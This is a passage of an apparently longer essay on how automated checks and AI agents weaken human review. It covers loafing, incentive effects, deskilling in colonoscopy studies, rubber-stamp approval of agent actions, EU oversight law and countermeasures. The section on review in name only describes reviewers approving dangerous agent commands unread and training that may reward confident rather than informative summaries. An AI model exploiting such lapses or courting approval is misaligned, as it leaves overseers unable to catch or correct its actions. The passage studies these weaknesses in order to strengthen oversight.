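Even so, the robot improved the result. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and if the students accepted all its correct marks, the team found about 94. A student alone would have found about 81, at the rate achieved on the five critical defects. If the students had paid full attention, the team would have found about 95, so loafing made the team miss about one more defect. The loss would be much larger for a kind of defect that the robot could never detect.

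### Attention to what gets measured

People may also neglect part of a check because nobody rewards it. The standard analysis comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who asked in 1991 how to pay someone whose job has several parts when only some are measurable. In a simple version, a worker spends effort $t_1$ on a measured task and $t_2$ on an unmeasured one, with rewards $a_1$ and $a_2$ per unit of effort. Only the total effort tires her, so she maximises

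$$a_1 t_1 + a_2 t_2 - C(t_1+t_2)$$

If $a_1$ is even slightly larger than $a_2$, each unit of effort earns more on the measured task, so the worker puts all her effort there. A stronger bonus for that task can therefore make her overall work worse. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage may then be better than any bonus, because people who don't mind doing some work will divide their effort more sensibly when no task pays extra.

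When a software team's manager counts the changes that pass all automated checks, programmers fix failed tests at once because failures delay the count. A reviewer who asks whether customers need the feature, or whether it will make next year's work harder, also delays the count but gets no credit for it. She may neglect those questions without deciding to, because an hour spent on failing checks always produces a visible result.

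The evidence on reviewers is mostly indirect. A team that judged code by counting passed checks would overlook the verbose code that METR's maintainers rejected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its unit tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These developers used the measurable result as a shortcut, but the finding does not show that incentives led them to do so. A direct test would vary what teams earn for passed checks and then count the design faults in the code they release.

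Automated checks can also increase human scrutiny, because a reviewer who cares about design has more time for it when a program settles the formatting and runs the tests. According to the economic argument, she will use the time that way only if the rewards allow it. Measuring the review itself doesn't necessarily help. If a manager counts comments per review, reviewers will write more comments, and the easiest ones to write are about trivial matters.

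### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in 1983. An operator who lets a machine run a process loses practice and loses track of what the process is doing. The machine handles the routine work and leaves her the unusual cases, which demand the most skill. The more the machine can do, the less prepared she is when it fails. (The loss of training for beginners, which Catalini and colleagues describe, is a separate problem, since it affects people who have not yet acquired the skill.)

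Colonoscopy provides the best-known evidence. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

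The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often men. Adjusting for age and sex left a clear drop, but could not correct for unrecorded differences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. One possible cause is that the doctors were busier. The same doctors did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, with and without AI, even leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for cancer, did not change.

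A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their use of AI.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that counted | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
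| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| When the later examinations took place | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |

Less experienced Norwegian doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and were at 36.3% after it was removed, which did not differ significantly from their starting point. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been an effect of switching back and forth between working with and without AI, which fades once people stop using it. The two studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one would not have detected the same change if the Polish doctors had mainly stopped finding very small growths.

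Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses, and bases his discussion of lost skill on the Polish study alone. Other results suggest that AI can help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. AI could plausibly teach beginners what to look for while making experts less watchful.

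Even if the Polish decline was real, the AI may have improved detection overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gains 8.1 points on examinations with AI and loses 6 on those without it, its overall detection rate rises when it uses AI for more than about 43% of examinations. The Polish centres used it for 53%. The calculation is less favourable for a reviewer whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because her unaided skill matters most on the items the machine gets wrong.

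### Review in name only

An organisation can keep a person in the process after she has stopped adding anything to it. Mitchell and colleagues explain how this happens with AI agents. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the job done. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, so she begins to judge by whether the summary sounds right. Approving an action keeps the work moving, and she loses time if she refuses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every decision the strongest form of control, but one that similarly turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

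Mitchell and colleagues add that these approvals may then influence the next version of the system. If a developer trains that version on what users approved, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training favours confident summaries over informative ones. They present this as a risk but do not measure it.

The central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", combines two ideas with unequal support. The permission experiment with Claude Code, in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is strong evidence that people can approve things without much scrutiny. The idea that overseeing AI also damages people's abilities over the long run has weaker support, which comes from self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

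Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn which actions deserve attention, as experienced nurses seem to have done with alarms. Mitchell and colleagues have a better answer to those who expect clearer explanations to solve the problem, because an explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict, as Google DeepMind found in its fact-checking experiments.

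Nominal review does most harm when the organisation relies on it in other decisions. Suppose an evaluator passes 100 bad items a month, and managers believe that reviewers catch 80 of them. The managers may reasonably decide that 20 errors a month don't justify a better evaluator. If the reviewers catch only five, 95 errors get through each month, and nobody improves the evaluator, partly because managers trusted the reviewers' signatures.

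In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame its human operator afterwards. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

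European law already tries to exclude token review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are made solely by machines. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators require any human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and knowledge to overrule the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing these systems must be able to interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. For some systems that identify people remotely, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement is consistent with Cymek's finding that second inspectors put in less effort when they can see the first inspector's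 marks.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules because they specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. An organisation could respond to this criticism by planting errors and measuring how many its overseers catch.

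### When little is lost

All five mechanisms are a problem only if the scrutiny they displace is worth having. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that much of it is not, because people cannot read as fast as AI writes, and reviewers who must approve everything will end up pretending to read it. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he wants machines to do all the checking.

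Some of the evidence supports removing human reviewers from some tasks. In the permission experiment, the testers caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. Collins draws a similar conclusion from the recruiters, whom he would remove from simple prediction tasks altogether. When people add so little, they can stop checking with almost no loss, and the organisation at least stops deceiving itself about its safeguards.

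The argument is weaker as a general rule, because the amount a machine writes does not determine how much a person has to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, but people had to examine only the statement and its definitions. A random audit of 300 items takes the same time whether the AI produced 10,000 or 10 million. Monperrus's solution also leaves machines to check machines, which works badly for faults that both the producing machine and the checking machine overlook. People cannot find out how many such faults there are without reading some of the items.

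Having machines do the trivial checks helps people concentrate on hard ones only if they use the time that way. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid noticed fewer events but steered no better, so the aid had not freed attention for the task they still did by hand. They also found the work just as demanding. Cymek cites a similar result from simulated chemical production, where people who saw a reliable partner's quality ratings checked much less themselves but put no more effort into a second task that was theirs alone.

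Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging. In Chen and Stratton's study of firms that adopted coding agents, labour spent on review rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so review time per pull request rose by about 6%. At the study's average changes, a firm that used to spend 80 hours on coding and 20 on review would now spend about 62 and 29, so roughly half of the 18 hours saved went into review. Most of that extra time was spent reviewing the additional pull requests, and only a small part on closer reading. If each change also became longer, reviewers may have spent less time on each line.

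The Swedish breast-screening trial saved radiologists a great deal of reading, but its published results do not show whether they spent the time on difficult images, other patients or shorter working days.

### Countermeasures

The simplest way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to ask for it before she sees the machine's result. Cymek's blinded inspectors did not loaf, and the German breast-screening software helped find cancers even though it showed its alerts only after a radiologist had called an examination normal. This practice also records independent results from the reviewer and the machine, which an organisation needs to measure correlated errors.

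Judging an item before seeing the evaluator's verdict takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the whole item. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Cymek's second inspectors worked faster when they could see the marks and found about as many targets, so judging first isn't always a better use of the reviewer's time. It makes the most sense for items where the evaluator is likely to miss things, such as the design of a large code change.

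Telling people to be careful does much less. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some participants that they must verify the aid's instructions, put the word "Verify" on the screen for others and gave some a partner. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Explaining how automation misleads people reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had trained in the use of AI. Alberdi (2009) suggests that such measures fail because people make these errors for several reasons, and training or new procedures address only some of them.

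Accountability may help if people feel it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots formally accountable did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. They may just have been more conscientious, so the finding doesn't show how an employer could create that feeling.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument implies that teams should reserve some time for review without a checklist, but the evidence for doing so is indirect. METR's maintainers found faults of style and design because they read whole changes and asked whether they would accept them. A team could set aside two hours a week to read changes this way after they have passed every check. It should pay reviewers for that time regardless of the results, because a quota of findings would soon lead them to look for whatever was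 easiest to find.

Regular unaided practice may not prevent skill loss. The World Economic Forum article compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. In the Polish study, however, doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided work did not protect them. The Norwegian results leave open the possibility that longer periods without AI would work better.

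An organisation can measure how much its evaluator displaces scrutiny by planting errors in the items reviewers check and hiding the evaluator's verdict on some of them. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 planted errors in a month. For 50 of them, chosen at random, she sees that the evaluator passed the item, and for the other 50 she sees no verdict. If she catches 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, seeing the verdict reduces her catches by about a quarter. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 18 points after one month and about 9 after four.
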